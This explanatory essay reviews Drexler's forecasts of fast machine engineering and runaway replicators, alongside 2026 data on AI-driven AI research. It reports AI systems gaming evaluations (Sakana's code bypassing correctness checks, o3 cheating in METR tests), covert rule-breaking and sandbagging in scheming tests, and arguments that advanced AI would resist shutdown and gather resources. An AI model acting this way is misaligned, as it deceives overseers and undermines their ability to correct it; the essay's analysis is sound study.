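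Design software can still exploit a weak evaluator. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that wrote code for Nvidia's graphics chips, with claimed speed-ups of ten to a hundred times. Outside programmers soon found that some of the code did not work as claimed. Sakana AI acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in the evaluation software that let it bypass the check for correct answers.

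### Designing ahead of the tools

Engineers normally design things that existing tools can make, then build them and learn from what goes wrong. Drexler thought that with molecular nanotechnology, they could design devices before the assemblers needed to build them existed. They could work from known physical laws, as engineers had with Voyager's cameras, and test the designs in simulation. He called this design-ahead. The designs would accumulate until the assembler breakthrough, when the first general-purpose assemblers worked, and people could then build them all at once. The new industry would begin with a full catalogue of devices instead of starting with crude ones and improving them over decades.

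Drexler concluded that automated engineering would bring the breakthrough sooner and make the jump after it larger. The first effect partly offsets the second, because an earlier breakthrough leaves less time to fill the catalogue of designs. The jump grows only if software speeds up design by a larger factor than it shortens the wait. If software made designers ten times as productive and cut a twenty-year wait to ten, the catalogue would be five times as large as without it. Drexler is probably right that the jump would be larger, provided the designs work.

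The Traveller fleets showed why that is a large proviso. With design-ahead, nobody can build the device and find the error, so any flaw in the simulator can go straight into the catalogue. Lenat had a similar doubt about molecular genetics, where he wrote that software for suggesting experiments sounded promising until one asked how it would evaluate them. Drexler's best protection is a generous margin for error, like the one he allowed in estimating the size of a replicator. But automated search tends to use up margins, because designs scored on weight or speed do better without the spare material that protects against a wrong calculation. Engineers would therefore have to write the margins into the rules.

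Protein design, the first step on Drexler's route to assemblers, gives some idea of how far simulation can be trusted. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold now predicts the folded shapes of many proteins well, and designers run such programs in reverse to search for a chain that should fold as they wish. *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (2025), by Martin Pacesa and colleagues, describes software that does this to propose proteins that should stick to a chosen target. Other calculations then filter out the doubtful ones. When the team made the remaining designs in the laboratory, between 10% and 100% worked, depending on the target.

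That success rate is excellent by the standards of the field, since designers used to test thousands of candidates to find a few that worked, but a catalogue of such designs would still need checking before anyone could build from it. A protein designer whose target falls at the 10% end of the range can make ten candidates and keep the one that binds. This approach would not work for a machine with a thousand such parts that all have to work together, and before the breakthrough nobody could make even one of the parts to test it. Engineers would probably spend most of the first years with working assemblers finding out which of the stored designs were wrong, though the assemblers would make each test much quicker.

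## How fast would machine-driven engineering go?

In chapter 5, Drexler estimates that a brain-like machine built by assemblers could think about a million times faster than a person. He expects this to speed up engineering enormously, though experiments would cause some delay. His estimate comes from comparing nerve cells with electronics, so it covers only speed, and a machine copied from a dull engineer would think faster without having better ideas.

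### Where the million comes from

Nerve cells pass signals to one another at synapses, junctions that respond in thousandths of a second. Drexler noted that experimental electronic switches already responded a hundred million times faster. Signals travel along nerve fibres between synapses at less than 100 metres per second, while electronic signals travel about a million times faster, at roughly a third of the speed of light. Drexler used the smaller ratio, because an electronic copy of the brain that sped up one step a hundred-millionfold and the other a millionfold would have to run at least a million times faster overall.

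Shorter wires would increase the speed further. Drexler thought the copied structure would fit in less than a cubic centimetre, compared with about 1,300 for a human brain. Each path would therefore be about eleven times shorter, and the machine could run more than ten million times faster than a brain. He went back to a factor of one million for his worked example because he expected heat to limit the speed.

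Learning is harder to speed up than signalling. As a person learns, synapses change their structure, new ones form and old ones disappear. Drexler therefore surrounded each electronic switch with a tiny computer and assemblers that would rebuild it as needed. But he allowed their molecular arms only about a million motions per second. In a machine running a million times faster than a brain, a change that takes the brain an hour has to finish in 3.6 milliseconds. That leaves time for 3,600 motions, which may be enough, but a change that takes the brain a second leaves time for only one. The designers would have to handle quick learning electronically, so they would need to understand how it works.

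The estimate also applies only to machines that copy the brain. Another kind of AI might need a thousand times as many steps for the same thought, or a thousandth as many, and nobody can tell which from switching speeds.

### The mug-sized computer

Drexler illustrated the estimate with an imaginary device, a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug. Circuits line its cooling channels, and a high-pressure pipe forces water through them from top to bottom. Power cables and bundles of optical fibre come out of the sides. Most of his numbers are easy to check.

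| Drexler's figure | Check |
|---|---|
| 15 megawatts of power | A brain uses roughly 15 watts, and a million times that is 15 megawatts |
| Three tons of boiling-hot water a minute | In American tons this is 45 kg a second, which 15 megawatts would heat by about 79°C, from room temperature to just under boiling |
| About a dollar of electricity every ten seconds | Ten seconds at 15 megawatts is 42 kilowatt-hours, so he assumed a price of about 2.4 cents each |
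| One engineer-year of work every ten seconds | Ten seconds times a million is ten million seconds, or 347 eight-hour days |

The arithmetic is sound. A year of 365 eight-hour days would take 10.5 seconds, and a more normal working year of 2,000 hours would take 7.2. The electricity price looks too low, but even at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the power for a year's work would cost about four dollars. The cooling is more demanding. A mug holds about a third of a litre, so at this rate of flow the water would have less than a hundredth of a second inside the block to pick up all the heat. That would require a great many very narrow channels, which is presumably why Drexler wanted assemblers to make the block.

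The calculation assumes, but cannot establish, that the machine spends no more energy on each signal than a nerve cell does. If it needed ten times as much, it would draw 150 megawatts or have to run ten times slower. The calculation also assumes that the machine contains the equivalent of a competent engineer, which somebody would first have to copy or create.

The most important assumption is that a year of engineering consists entirely of thought. Suppose an engineer spends 99% of the year thinking and 1% waiting for parts, test results or a customer's answer. A machine that thinks a million times faster but waits just as long will need more than three and a half days for the same work, which makes it only about a hundred times faster than the engineer. The part of a job that does not speed up limits the gain for the whole, a principle computer designers call Amdahl's law. To work a million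 times faster overall, the machine could wait no more than a millionth of the original time, or about 30 seconds for each year of the engineer's work.

Drexler also considered using more minds. He cited John McCarthy, a founder of AI research at Stanford, who pointed out that if one human-equivalent mind fits in a metal skull, ten thousand cooperating minds fit in a building. Drexler added that a large power plant could run each of them ten thousand times faster than a person. At 15 watts per brain at human speed, that would take 1.5 gigawatts, which a large plant can supply. A large team can also divide up a design and pursue several ideas at once, but it still has to wait for its experiments.

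### Waiting for experiments

Drexler anticipated this objection and granted that experiments would slow automated engineers, but by less than one might expect. He argued that engineers in 1986 needed so many tests because ordinary materials behave unpredictably. He gave the example of a new alloy forged and then bent ten million times. Tiny cracks weaken it, and the cracks depend on processing details that nobody can fully predict. He expected assemblers to build every part exactly to specification, so designers could calculate its behaviour and would experiment only when that was quicker or cheaper, or when they lacked some basic knowledge.

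He also expected the remaining experiments to go faster. Assemblers would build small apparatus in minutes, with no parts to order, and molecular arms would move a million times a second. He thought it would be easy to run a million experiments at once.

Working at small scale does remove most of the delay. A test machine that bends a metal bar 50 times a second needs 2.3 days to reach ten million bends, which would feel like more than 6,000 years to a mind running a million times faster. A microscopic lever that moves a million times a second gets there in ten seconds, or about four months to the same mind. This works only if the small sample fails in the same way as the large part, which seems reasonable for a uniform block of diamond but less so for a wing full of joints.

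Running a million tests in parallel helps when researchers know beforehand which tests they want, but much less when each test depends on the result of the last. Twenty rounds of testing that take a day each still take twenty days, however many samples go into each round. Other experiments take a fixed amount of time, whatever equipment researchers use. A doctor who wants to know whether patients are healthy five years after a treatment has to wait five years, and Voyager 1 took three years to reach Saturn.

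A larger gap in the argument is that Drexler's quick experiments require assemblers. Until the first ones work, an automated engineer has to use ordinary laboratories, where deliveries take time, equipment breaks and chemistry is slow. His answer is therefore fairly convincing for the years after the assembler breakthrough but weak for the years before it, when the engineers would still be trying to build the first assembler.

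### The leap and the plateau

Drexler expected AI and assemblers to speed each other up. This would become a loop once AI systems ran on computers built by assemblers, because those systems would design everything else, including better assemblers. With designs already stored from design-ahead, many fields would quickly advance to the limits of natural law and stop there, on what he called a "lofty plateau".

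Drexler expected progress to stop because engineering runs into physical limits. No cable can be stronger than its chemical bonds, no signal can travel faster than light, and no engine can exceed the efficiency that thermodynamics allows. A designer within a few percent of such a limit has only those few percent left to gain, however fast the designer thinks.

The loop is also limited, because assemblers speed up Drexler's AI by giving it better hardware, and hardware has limits. Once assemblers have built a computer near those limits, the next one will be hardly any faster. The loop might therefore repeat only a few times, although the first cycle could bring an enormous gain in speed.

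The plateau is most believable where engineers can measure success with a single number, such as strength or speed. Its location is harder to see in medicine or software, where there are too many possible designs for any machine to search and people keep changing what they want. Drexler claimed it only for "many areas of technology", which allows for these exceptions.

### Good's intelligence explosion

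The mathematician I. J. Good had described a different loop twenty years earlier, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966). He opened by declaring that human survival depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* gives his argument: designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. The result would be an "intelligence explosion", and the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

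Each round of Good's loop produces a better designer, while each round of Drexler's produces mainly a faster computer. Drexler mentioned AI systems that build better AI systems in only one sentence, in chapter 11. His forecast of a leap doesn't depend on that idea, because he could reach the millionfold figure with a machine that copied the human mind without ever improving on it.

Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but his definition alone doesn't establish this, because a machine that designs slightly better machines might find each improvement harder than the last. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* explains the modern form of the question, in which AI systems do the research that makes AI software more efficient. More efficient software lets the same chips run more digital researchers, who make further improvements.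 The pace of progress then depends on *r*, the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

In the simplest model, with a fixed stock of chips and research that speeds up in proportion to software efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If *r* is one half, each takes twice as long as the last, so progress soon slows. If *r* is 2, each takes about 71% as long, and with a first doubling of twelve months, the model predicts infinitely many doublings within about 41 months. No real process can do that, so any accelerating loop of this kind must eventually hit some other limit and level off, though it may do so far below the physical limits that Drexler had in mind.

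According to 80,000 Hours, estimates from past research on AI software suggest a good chance that *r* is above 1, although it could be lower. In March 2025, Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, took into account both this feedback and the constraints that eventually slow it down. He estimated that AI would most likely make three years of progress in one year, and possibly ten. For technology as a whole, Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI could drive a century of progress in a few years. If "a few" means five, that is a twentyfold speedup, whereas at Drexler's full millionfold rate a century of progress would take 53 minutes.

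Forethought also studies an "industrial explosion", in which machines build more machines with little human labour. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill describe three phases. AI systems first direct human workers, then autonomous machines reproduce themselves, and atomically precise manufacturing comes last. The last phase is close to what Drexler envisioned, but he expected molecular machinery to arrive early enough to make the fast AI possible. Forethought expects fast AI to come first and to rely on ordinary factories for some time.

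The pace would depend on how long factories take to build. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* discusses an estimate based on input-output tables, which economists use to record how much each industry buys from the others. On that estimate, an economy of machines could double about once a year if labour were free. Davidson and MacAskill also consider the case for doubling every week. Even a week is about 600 times as long as the seventeen minutes Drexler gave his replicator to copy itself, because steelworks and power stations are much bulkier than assemblers and take much longer to build.

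### AI speeding up AI research in 2026

Drexler's hardware loop has not begun because nobody has an assembler, but the software loop has begun. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, includes an index of how much of the company's own AI research and development its AI model Claude performs. The scale runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

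According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI led or collaborated closely with people on more than 90% of the work, and none of it was fully autonomous. About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. That is three times the number of minds in McCarthy's building, though each agent is far less capable than the minds he imagined.

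*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. Using Claude to grade Claude is a weakness, although a steady bias could not easily produce a rise from 1% to 26% in six months.

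The index measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. Even if the 26% were a share of working time and Claude did it instantly, Amdahl's law would limit the speedup to about 1.35 times. Anthropic has met this limit in practice. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more code, human review of it became the constraint. Drexler worried about a different bottleneck, engineers having to wait for experiments.

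The need for experiments also limits the speed of AI research. Researchers test ideas by training models, and thinking faster doesn't make the chips run faster. In April 2026 Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was then seeing among its staff. If that gain was fourfold, researchers would have to work about 40 times faster. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputed the estimate in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Mythos is one of Anthropic's models). It thought a factor of about five would be enough, and understood a model from another group, the AI Futures Project, to imply about eight.

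These numbers give a rough idea of what a millionfold faster researcher might achieve without more chips. If the pace of progress doubles every time researchers speed up by a fixed factor, a millionfold speedup would make progress about 380 times faster on Redwood Research's figure, 100 times on the AI Futures figure and 13 times on Anthropic's. Such a long extrapolation isn't reliable, but even on the highest estimate, waiting would eliminate more than 99.9% of Drexler's millionfold speedup.

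Newer evidence suggests that the acceleration is already substantial. In November 2026 METR, which had investigated Anthropic with access to internal information, concluded that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's work on AI probably caused most of the increase. The blogger thezvi quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report published with the model. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a large acceleration.

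METR also found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the pace from increasing further, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't judge it. In thezvi's view, a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without people, less than a year away. A doubling is a short trend to extrapolate from, and the extrapolation assumes that removing people from the last tasks will be no harder than removing them from the first.

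The cause of the doubling is less certain than the doubling itself. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found a similar jump in April 2024, when the best score on its index of capabilities began to rise 90% faster. The jump coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. AI systems were doing little of the research in 2024, so a new training method can evidently produce a jump like this without a feedback loop. METR has to separate the two effects using a fairly short record.

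Progress is also uneven at an earlier stage of training, before models are turned into useful assistants. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI the same month, reports how well the company's successive models predict the next piece of text at that stage. On OpenAI's scale, where lower is better, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and the latest models score below 0.8. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later, and that a steep improvement began with GPT-5.3. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that OpenAI's measurement method produced part of this pattern. If the pattern is real, an observer in 2025 would have seen a plateau shortly before the steepest improvement.

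Anthropic acknowledged in June 2026 that the trend might stall, either because it is an S-curve or because energy and chips run short. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that the company thought this unlikely, since it saw no flattening. This is only weak evidence that growth will continue, because an S-curve looks much like an exponential until it begins to bend. In the company's middle scenario, people still set the direction, and 100 of them do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. That would multiply each person's output by a hundred to a thousand, which is at least a thousand times less than the speedup of the engineer in the coffee mug.

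## How could thinking machines displace people?

Drexler discusses the danger from thinking machines in only a few paragraphs of chapter 11. He argues that machines will improve much faster than living things, and that advanced AI systems might gather enough knowledge and power to displace people, "depending on their natures and their goals". Later writers concentrated on the goals, because the book never explains why a machine designed by people would have goals harmful to people.

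### The argument in chapter 11

Drexler starts from the theory of variation and selection in chapter 2. Genes change slowly, and evolution has left every organism on Earth dependent on the same basic DNA, RNA and ribosomes. But engineers can revise a design in months and switch to any material that works better. Drexler concludes that machines will go far beyond the limits of life, in thinking as well as in manufacturing.

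He then says that AI systems able to work together as people do will out-think whole societies. By the figures in chapter 5, ten thousand minds in one building, each running ten thousand times faster than a person, would do as much thinking as 100 million people. But much of what a society knows is unwritten and scattered among its members, so the machines would have to gather it. Drexler also assumes that the systems would cooperate, though those built by rival companies might spend much of their effort working against one another.

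Finally, Drexler observes that knowledge can bring power and power can bring knowledge. An AI system that designs a valuable drug could earn money to buy laboratories and computers, which could lead to more discoveries. Successful companies already grow this way, but their owners can spend the profits on something else. He doesn't say why an AI system would keep its gains instead of handing them to its owner.

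People can also cause displacement themselves. Cars improved faster than horses, and people soon kept far fewer horses, although cars had no goals. Drexler's separate warning about states that no longer need workers is closer to this case. For the machines themselves to be the threat, they would have to act toward a goal that leaves people out.

### Why winning does not make the winner valuable

Drexler insists that machines which defeated people might be superior only in "brute competitive ability", and he makes the same point about gray goo. He is rejecting the idea that evolution is progress and that whatever replaces humanity must therefore be an improvement. Spiegelman's test-tube experiment is a good counterexample, because the RNA that won was a short strand that did nothing except get copied quickly.

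This seems right, since the traits that help a competitor survive may have nothing to do with kindness, curiosity or anything else people care about. But the argument doesn't settle whether a particular successor would be worthless. Someone who thinks a civilisation of happy, inquisitive machines would be a fine replacement for humanity can agree with everything Drexler says here.

The closest later idea is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated and defended in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends. A machine could excel at all of these and have no final goal except counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

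Drexler's claim is about how to judge the outcome of a competition, while Bostrom's is about which minds are possible. A reader could accept Drexler's claim and reject Bostrom's by holding that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is morally right and act on it. Drexler's phrase about natures and goals shows that he assumes this view is wrong, but he gives no argument.

Bostrom replies that even if there are moral facts, and even if anyone who fully grasped them would feel moved to obey, a machine could be superb at planning without having the faculty needed to grasp them. This reply works partly because he defines intelligence so narrowly, but his definition is the one that matters for safety, since a machine needs planning ability, not wisdom, to displace people. Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version of the thesis, arguing among other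 things that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are physically possible.

The thesis doesn't cover which goals engineers are likely to produce. Bostrom adds that building a machine with a chosen goal might be hard in practice, whether the goal is kind or absurd. But he thinks a machine that only calculates digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare.

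### Where would the harmful goals come from?

The best-known answer is that a machine could do great harm while pursuing a harmless goal. Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) opens with a chess-playing robot. Omohundro argues that, without special precautions, a sufficiently advanced one would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He calls such tendencies "drives" and expects them in advanced systems of any design "unless explicitly counteracted".

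Bostrom credits Omohundro with pioneering the idea and restates it as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain intermediate goals are useful for reaching almost any final goal. Suppose a machine's goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. It will calculate more if it still exists next year, so it has a reason to avoid destruction. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, because it would calculate fewer digits if it had a different one. More intelligence, better technology and more raw materials would also help. People might try to switch the machine off, and they are made of usable matter, so it has reasons to get rid of them even if it isn't hostile toward them.

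In chapter 11, Drexler describes how knowledge and power could feed each other, but he doesn't explain why a machine with an unrelated goal would want to start that process and keep it going, as Bostrom does. Bostrom lists molecular nanotechnology among the technologies that would serve an extremely wide range of final goals. This gives AI a reason to develop assemblers, whereas in *Engines of Creation* assemblers make AI faster. Bostrom's mention of nanotechnology shows that he knew the subject, but not that he took his argument from Drexler.

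Instrumental convergence applies only to certain kinds of machine. An ordinary chess program chooses moves on a board and cannot plan around a power switch, because its model of the world does not contain one. Omohundro's robot needs a model of the world that includes itself as a machine in a room, and it must be able to look ahead beyond the current game and act on what it finds. That description fits a general-purpose AI agent much better than a chess program.

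A modest goal offers less protection than it seems to. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep using resources to recount them, becoming very slightly more certain each time. But he assumes that using more resources has no downside for the machine. If its designers gave it a reason to save electricity, it would stop when another check was no longer worth the power. Engineers therefore have to get this trade-off right, and the likelihood of disaster depends on how hard that is.

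Bostrom also says that the strongest case for unlimited expansion concerns a superintelligence without serious rivals. If there were several such machines, he says, strategic considerations would complicate the reasoning in ways that nobody fully understands. Extending the case to Drexler's society of cooperating AI systems would therefore need a further argument, which neither he nor Drexler supplies.

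### Could evolution supply them?

Drexler might have answered from his own theory. If machines copy themselves with occasional changes, the versions that spread best will become common, whatever their designers wanted. Spiegelman's RNA strands that resisted the cutting enzyme replaced the others in the test tube, though nobody had given them a goal. AI systems could similarly come to protect themselves and gather resources simply because the ones that did so left more copies.

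The speed of this process depends on who controls the copying. Suppose one copy in a thousand has a change that makes it multiply 10% faster per generation. Its descendants will make up half the population after about 73 generations. Drexler's hypothetical replicator copies itself in seventeen minutes, and at that rate 73 generations take less than a day. If a company tests and releases one generation a year, the same change takes 73 years to spread that far, which would probably give somebody time to notice it.

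People who control the copying also decide which versions succeed. Over thousands of years, farmers have bred cattle that are much easier to manage than their wild ancestors. An AI system that frightened its customers would sell badly. So a theory of selection can predict docile machines as easily as ambitious ones, depending on what does the selecting. Bostrom's comparison with aliens supports this. An evolved alien would probably care about food, injury and offspring, but a designed mind need not care about any of them.

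The evolutionary argument is stronger when people select systems with a test that doesn't measure what they want. Lenat wanted useful rules from EURISKO, but its heuristic H59 scored well by claiming credit for other heuristics' discoveries. Training a modern AI model also selects for whatever scores well, which may differ from what the trainers wanted, so a designed system can acquire tendencies that nobody intended. Such a tendency could lead to displacement only if it were a lasting aim that also operated outside the test, and H59 had no such aim.

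Drexler's plan to copy the brain is the most direct way a machine could acquire a motive to displace people. Bostrom notes that a machine copied from a person might inherit the person's motives, though the copying could corrupt them. Many people want to survive and some want to rule, so ordinary human motives would explain why a copy of an ambitious person that thought a million times faster was dangerous. The copy might also inherit a conscience. Drexler doesn't discuss either possibility in chapter 11, although the copied brain is his main example of a very fast mind.

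### The genie machine

In chapter 5 Drexler describes a form of the danger that requires no ambition. A genie machine is an AI system that controls assemblers. Drexler summarizes it in a line that COMPUTE! quoted in 1987: "What you ask for, it will produce." He adds that Arabian legend and common sense both give reason to take the dangers of such machines very seriously.

He doesn't say exactly what would go wrong, but the legends suggest at least two possibilities. A wicked owner could ask for something terrible, and a machine that worked perfectly would provide it. Or a decent owner could ask carelessly. If someone requests the strongest bridge that can be built across a river by Friday and doesn't mention the houses on the bank, a machine that treats the request as a complete list of requirements might use the houses for material.

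AI researchers call a careless request a misspecified goal. The problem resembles design software exploiting an error in its simulator, except that the error is in the request. With ordinary tools, the owner usually has time to notice the mistake, because building takes months and the builders ask questions. A machine that designs and builds within minutes removes both protections. Drexler's few sentences on the genie machine therefore explain how harm could happen better than anything in chapter 11.

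Drexler expected engineering systems to come before conversational ones, which would make the problem worse. A machine with knowledge of stresses and materials but little knowledge of people would be the most likely to take a request literally. Language models, by contrast, learn from what people write, which usually teaches them that people want to keep their houses. But they don't always act on what they have learned, as o3's cheating in METR's tests showed.

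### "Plot and scheme"

In an endnote, Drexler warns that a machine able to pass the Turing test could "plot and scheme", perhaps persuading people to give it more information and ability. His reasoning appears to be that a machine must be able to plot as people do in order to imitate them convincingly. Even if so, the machine might not have any goal that would lead it to scheme. The inference also assumes a demanding test. GPT-4.5 passed in five-minute conversations that were mostly small talk, which required no plotting beyond pretending to be human.

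In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured the persuasive part directly, in four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging text messages, typically for about 14 minutes, with a person or an AI model arguing for it. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with that of people who had chatted with an AI model about something non-political.

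The 56 elite debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for a £1,000 prize. Forty-three later returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The table gives the shift in points that each group produced and the AI's additional shift.

| Human persuaders | Shift | AI's lead |
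|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional fundraising canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years collecting for that charity raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

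The AI won mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. This fits the earlier research reviewed in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which found that a wealth of facts was a main source of AI's persuasive power but had mixed results on whether tailoring messages to the individual helps much. The evidence suggests that AI persuades people mainly by producing more arguments than they can check, rather than by exploiting their individual weaknesses.

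That is still a problem for anyone supervising such a machine. Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and that whether participants thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. The researchers mention that a misaligned AI system could sway the people who audit it.

The experiments differ from what Drexler's endnote describes in several ways. The participants had a single short conversation with little at stake, while an engineer deciding whether to give a machine more access can wait a week and ask a colleague. Among participants whom the researchers questioned again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But an operator may talk to the same system every day, and nobody knows whether the effect builds up over repeated conversations. Most importantly, the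 researchers assigned the positions that the models argued for, so the study measures skill at persuasion but doesn't show whether a model would use that skill for purposes of its own.

Tests for deception come closer to that question. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They put models into more than 180 artificial situations and counted "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13% of cases. After it was trained to reason about written rules against deception before acting, the rate fell to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement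 may disappear when a model believes the situation is real.

Sceptics doubt that such results deserve the word "scheming". The neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield, who also co-wrote the persuasion study, and his colleagues argued in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that research on AI scheming resembles the attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Researchers then relied on striking anecdotes and read human intentions into the animals' behaviour. Summerfield's group saw the same habits in the AI research and said it lacked a clear theory of what would count as scheming.

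The criticism is strongest against single transcripts in which a model appears to plot. A count over many situations is better evidence, and the fall from 13% to 0.4% at least shows that training can change the behaviour. The researchers built situations that gave o3 a reason or an opportunity to deceive, so the 13% does not estimate how often it deceives ordinary users. They also did not test whether a model would talk its operators into giving it more access, which is what Drexler's endnote describes.

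## What did the book say about runaway replicators?

The other threat in chapter 11 is replicating assemblers. They can run out of control with no plan and hardly any intelligence, as long as they can copy themselves and have something to make the copies from. The argument for taking them seriously begins with a calculation in chapter 4.

### The doubling calculation

Drexler imagines his billion-atom replicator in a bottle of chemicals, copying itself every thousand seconds. If only the original made copies, they would amount to just a speck after a century. But the copies also make copies, so one replicator becomes 68 billion in ten hours. The table continues the doubling, assuming that the average atom weighs as much as a carbon atom.

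| Time | Doublings | Total mass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 36 | 1.4 milligrams |
| 18 hours | about 65 | a metric ton |
| 38 hours | about 138 | the Earth |
| 43 hours | about 156 | the Sun |

The book correctly says that the replicators would weigh a ton in less than a day and as much as the Earth in less than two. It then allows another four hours for them to reach the mass of the Sun and planets, which should be about five. The Sun is 333,000 times heavier than the Earth, so the replicators would need 18 more doublings, whatever each one weighs. The error is unimportant, but the milligram figure matters because nobody would see an outbreak in its first ten hours without looking for it.

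Drexler admits that the bottle would run dry long before any of this happened. Bacteria double about as fast in good conditions, yet in billions of years they have not outweighed the Earth. The calculation shows how quickly a replicator would reach its limits, but not where those limits are, because it leaves out energy, raw materials and transport. In a solid lump of replicators, for example, only those near the surface can reach fresh material, so growth slows to the speed at which the edge advances.

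It also leaves out heat, which Drexler considers a few pages later for a different purpose. He says that if assemblers built a slab a metre thick in a day, the heat from each square metre could cook hundreds of steaks and might fry the machinery.

### Gray goo

In chapter 11, Drexler reasoned that assemblers could build everything ribosomes build and more, so replicators made of assemblers could do everything living things do and more. Early transistor computers beat the best vacuum-tube computers because they had better parts, and he thought early replicators could beat modern organisms for the same reason. He warned that artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of 1986 could crowd out real plants. Tough artificial bacteria that ate anything could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere "to dust in a matter of days".

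People who followed nanotechnology already called the threat of runaway replicators the gray goo problem, though the replicators need not be gray or gooey. Drexler concludes that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers".

The physicist Freeman Dyson had already raised this worry in a 1972 lecture, saying that self-reproducing machines, used unwisely, offered "a rapid road to ecological disaster" (quoted in Freitas and Merkle, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, 2004).

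The argument from better parts supports the claim that someone could build such a replicator. It gives much less support to the warning about "accidents", because transistor computers beat vacuum-tube computers at a job that engineers had designed both to do. In chapter 4, Drexler describes assemblers that grow a rocket engine inside a steel vat, using fluids that an operator pumps in. If some of that fluid leaked onto a lawn, the assemblers in it could not digest grass unless somebody had designed them to.

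### Energy, distance and heat

Robert Freitas, a researcher at Zyvex, a company that hoped to build assemblers, worked out some of the missing limits. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, started with a replicator even faster than Drexler's, with 70 million atoms and a copying time of about 100 seconds. With nothing to slow them down, its descendants would use up the carbon in all living things in about two hours. ("Ecophagy" is his word for the eating of an ecosystem.)

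Replicators could not get enough energy to reach the later rows of the table. Natural radioactivity in ordinary rock gives less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, while the nanomachine designs of the time needed at least 100,000 watts. Replicators would therefore consume living things, which supply both carbon and fuel. But all life on Earth weighs only about a billionth as much as the planet, so the doubling would stop about 32 steps before the replicators matched the Earth's mass.

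Some elements would also run short. Existing designs contained up to 8% sulphur, but living things contain about 0.2%, so Freitas estimated that waiting for sulphur could make copying up to 41 times slower. A designer could avoid much of such delays by choosing other materials.

Distance would slow an accidental release more than an attack. Replicators released by accident in one place and drifting on the wind at 10 metres per second would need about a month to cover the Earth. An attacker with aircraft could release them in thousands of places, and from 10,000 evenly spaced places they would need six hours.

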